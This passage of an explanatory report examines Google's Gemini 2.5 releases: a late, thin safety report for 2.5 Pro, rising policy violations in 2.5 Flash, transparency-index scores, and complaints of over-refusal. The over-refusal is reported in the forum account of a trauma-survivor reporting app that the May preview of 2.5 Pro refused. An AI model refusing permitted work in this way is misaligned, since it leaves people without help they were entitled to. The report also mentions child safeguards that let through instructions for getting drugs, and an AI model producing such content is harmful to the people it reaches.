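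Google's best reply is that its app guidelines allow for artistic purposes. This may excuse some of the flagged fiction, but not the real violations that Google's own account implies.

Google could also say that no model follows its rules perfectly, and it warned in 2024 that Gemini would sometimes break them. The important question is then how many violations of each kind Google will tolerate, and it does not publish those limits.

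### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The argument about disclosure began with 2.5 Pro, about a month before the press reported the scores for 2.5 Flash. Google released 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote in Fortune on 9 April that this appeared to break several voluntary promises:

- **The White House, July 2023.** Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release that was more powerful than existing models, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.
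- **The G7, October 2023.** Google committed to a code of conduct under which developers publicly report their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
- **Seoul, May 2024.** Google promised to be open about how it assesses risks and what part outsiders play. It could withhold details that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed their benefit to society.

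A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told Fortune on 2 April that the company tested the model before releasing it and that documentation was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute had tested it. Nolan and Kahn thought this silence might itself break the Seoul promise. Google lists an unnamed "government body" among its outside testers in the later technical report.

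Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and found its lateness and lack of detail "worrisome". He objected particularly to the absence of red-teaming results, and suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until the full release.

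Google's statement of 2 April contradicts Bankston's first explanation, and its later conduct fits the second. Google told Fortune that it would release a more detailed technical report with the final version and publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". It called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

Others shared Bankston's dissatisfaction. According to Dataconomy (2025), Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, said Google had provided too little information for anyone to verify whether it was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside, another policy specialist, pointed out that Google had last reported on tests for dangerous capabilities in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had also not yet published a card for 2.5 Flash, though a spokesperson said one was "coming soon".

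### Did Google break its promises?

Google did not explain in its statement why the accusation was inaccurate. It may have meant that a preview is not a full release, or that its promises set no deadline. The passages Fortune quotes contain none. The first defence is weak because developers could already use 2.5 Pro, Google was making it widely available to American college students, and the company advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The second may be correct on the wording, but a safety report that arrives three weeks late can't help someone decide whether to use the model in the first week.

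Google published the technical report on 17 June, twelve weeks after the first release and on the day 2.5 Pro became generally available. It included the red-teaming rates that Bankston had found missing in April. Google had therefore kept to its announced schedule, but critics had objected to that schedule as well as to the missing model card.

Bankston also worried that with one report per family, Google would stop publishing results for specialised versions, which can behave quite differently from the model they are based on. Related models did differ in the 2.5 family, where image violations rose in 2.5 Flash but fell in Flash-Lite with thinking on, though Google gave each of these models its own card and scores.

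Google was less thorough in testing 2.5 Flash for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It relied on its tests of 2.5 Pro, reasoning that 2.5 Flash was less capable and so unlikely to reach a critical level. This is a reasonable way to judge a model's abilities, but it doesn't show how willing the model is to help, because a less capable model can still answer more readily.

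The White House promise covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones, so it probably did not require Google to report on 2.5 Flash. Google's own model card shows OpenAI's o4-mini beating 2.5 Flash on several benchmarks, including a mathematics test on which o4-mini scored 92.7% and 2.5 Flash 72.0%. Google still published the safety regressions and marked them in red, though it could have left them out if it had wanted to hide them.

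But the card also lacks figures for three of the four kinds of safety test Google lists in it: human red teaming, automated red teaming and assurance evaluations. Google gives figures only for the fourth kind, development evaluations.

### How matters stood in December 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Google lost 6 points, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. Part of the decline may come from changes to the indicators, which the team had revised substantially since 2024. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and another team member reviewed his contributions.

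Google earned 41 points, almost exactly the average. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the reason for each point. The report covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the gaps also apply to 2.5 Flash.

| Does Google disclose... | Point | Graders' reason |
|---|---|---|
| what the model may and may not do? | Yes | Google lists the content it prohibits |
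| how it wants the model to respond? | Yes | Google publishes its rules on helpfulness and refusals |
| the results of its risk evaluations? | No | Most listed risks lack precise figures |
| the code and prompts for those evaluations? | No | Google withholds them |
| who tested the model before release? | No | Google describes the outside groups but doesn't name them |
| how users can give feedback, and what they report? | No | Google provides no summary of the feedback |
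| the default system prompt? | No | Google withholds it |

Google got credit for stating its rules but much less for showing how well the model follows them. For the risk results, it submitted the conclusion of its manual review, which the graders did not accept as a precise measurement. The graders wanted figures for most of the ten risks Google had listed, which were six kinds of harmful content and four dangerous capabilities. They found figures only for the four capabilities, and adding the red-teaming rate for dangerous content would have made five, still not a majority.

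Google has not published a summary of user feedback. In the index's sample answer, an imaginary company reports that its users complain about over-refusals. If Google published such a summary for the months before and after it introduced 2.5, outsiders could check whether users noticed the correction.

Google argues that disclosing details about its training data can help attackers, and it cites safety and security for withholding what others would need to reproduce its safeguard tests. It gave Stanford no reason for withholding the code and prompts from its risk evaluations. Keeping the prompts secret is defensible, but that doesn't justify withholding a violation rate for hate speech.

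Outsiders have some evidence, so the claim that they can't judge at all is also too strong. Yan and colleagues gave 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash the same prompts and, on most kinds of input, found a change in the same direction as Google did. Outsiders mainly lack a way to establish how many violations there were and how serious they were.

### OpenAI and Meta

Other companies were disclosing less too. Kahn and Nolan reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing it, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". It published a report for o3 and o4-mini when it released them. In the same week, it dropped persuasion from the risks it would assess before a release and, according to Kahn and Nolan, said it might ship a model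 posing a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. These changes to safety reports and release decisions don't show whether either company also trained its models to refuse less, but The Future of Free Speech found that refusals across models had declined since 2024.

### The complaint that Gemini stayed too strict

Some developers and writers think Google loosened Gemini too little or later tightened it again. Google concedes in the model card for 2.5 Flash that the model can still sound "preachy", but that is a fault of tone, which a model can have even if it answers every question.

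A more serious case is Jack Darcy's app for trauma survivors, which turned their accounts into structured reports that they could take to the police, a lawyer or a therapist. According to the forum post *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the developers had their own safety filter, which survivors could switch off, and were negotiating a contract with Google worth at least $10,000 a month when the May preview of 2.5 Pro began refusing. Another developer replied that Google had silently redirected requests for the March version to the May one. If so, the app's developers could not simply go back to the model that had worked.

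A third user answered that the May version was for feedback and testing, not for production. This is a reasonable warning to developers, but it is hard to reconcile with the release of 2.5 Pro to a large public audience. Anyone who accepts it should also expect Google to document previews promptly, because people who know a model's limits give more useful feedback.

The case does not show that the whole 2.5 family was too strict. *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a post on the same forum, describes Gemini 2.5 as "a real creative tool" that gave the writer freedom and control. The writer liked Gemini 3 even more and complains only about the aggressive filters that came with a later update, so the complaint is compatible with Google's account of the 2.5 models.

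Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the best-known advocate of looser products, told the company's AI staff to stop "building nanny products", according to a headline in The Verge. The message was apparently the February 2025 memo in which he also recommended a 60-hour week (Fortune, 2025). Brin had great influence over Gemini and shared the complaint about excessive caution, but the quoted words don't specify which refusals he wanted to remove or whether he would have accepted more policy violations in return.

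### Competition, politics and the timing

Google was trying to reduce refusals well before Brin's memo, which came about a month before the first release of 2.5 Pro. The company had almost certainly published its aim of reducing non-responses by July 2024, and in September 2024 it promised fewer refusals from new versions of Gemini 1.5. The memo could have encouraged Google to go further. Violations in 2.5 Flash did rise between the April preview and the final version, but no evidence connects that rise to the memo.

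Google's plan to refuse less was older than the Trump administration, which limits how far politics can explain it. Nolan and Kahn suggest that a friendlier government in Washington may have encouraged companies to relax their safety commitments. The administration had withdrawn a Biden-era order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance put pro-growth policies ahead of safety at a summit in Paris. Politics is a more plausible influence on the late safety report, since Google had made its first promise to the previous government, but this is an inference from timing alone.

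Competition is a better explanation, because it was present throughout. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that companies felt more pressure than before to be first and dominant. She was speaking about rushed releases, but the same pressure probably applies to refusals, since a user whose request is refused can try another company's chatbot. The writer who praised Gemini 2.5 had turned to it after becoming disappointed with GPT.

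Outside pressure can also make Google stricter. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google announced in 2026 that it would direct some users to a support hotline. The announcement came after lawsuits alleged that chatbots from Google and its rivals lead people to harm themselves.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Counting how many of the additional flagged replies were grader errors would help settle this dispute. Google could also test Darcy's complaint by running the same survivors' accounts through the March and May versions of 2.5 Pro and counting the refusals.

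A violation rate can't settle whether a tool should write offensive fiction on request. Two people could read the same hundred replies, agree that ninety contain hateful dialogue for novels, and still disagree about whether 2.5 Flash had improved. The phrase "not egregious" obscures this disagreement because it combines a description of the replies with a judgment about how much they matter.

The argument for writing such fiction is that a novel about the 1930s needs believable Nazi characters, and that a refusal treats the novelist as a suspect when she could write the speech herself. The argument against is that a convincing speech works equally well as propaganda outside the story, and a model can produce hundreds of them in an afternoon. Google has committed itself to parts of both arguments, since it calls Gemini a steerable tool that may produce offensive work and also forbids hate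 speech.

One possible compromise is to let adults choose how permissive the filters are. In "Our approach", Google says it is exploring adjustable filters that would let users enable "a broader range of responses". But turning off a filter doesn't stop the model itself from refusing, and Darcy's developers still got refusals with every filter off. To give users this choice, Google would have to train a fairly permissive model and rely on filters to protect everyone who had not opted in.

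Under that design, a higher violation rate for the model alone could be deliberate and fairly harmless, provided the filters work and are on by default. But Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default for developers who use 2.5 Flash through the API, and its extra safeguards for children let through instructions for getting drugs. Someone who sees nothing wrong with offensive fiction for adults could therefore still object to how Google released the model.
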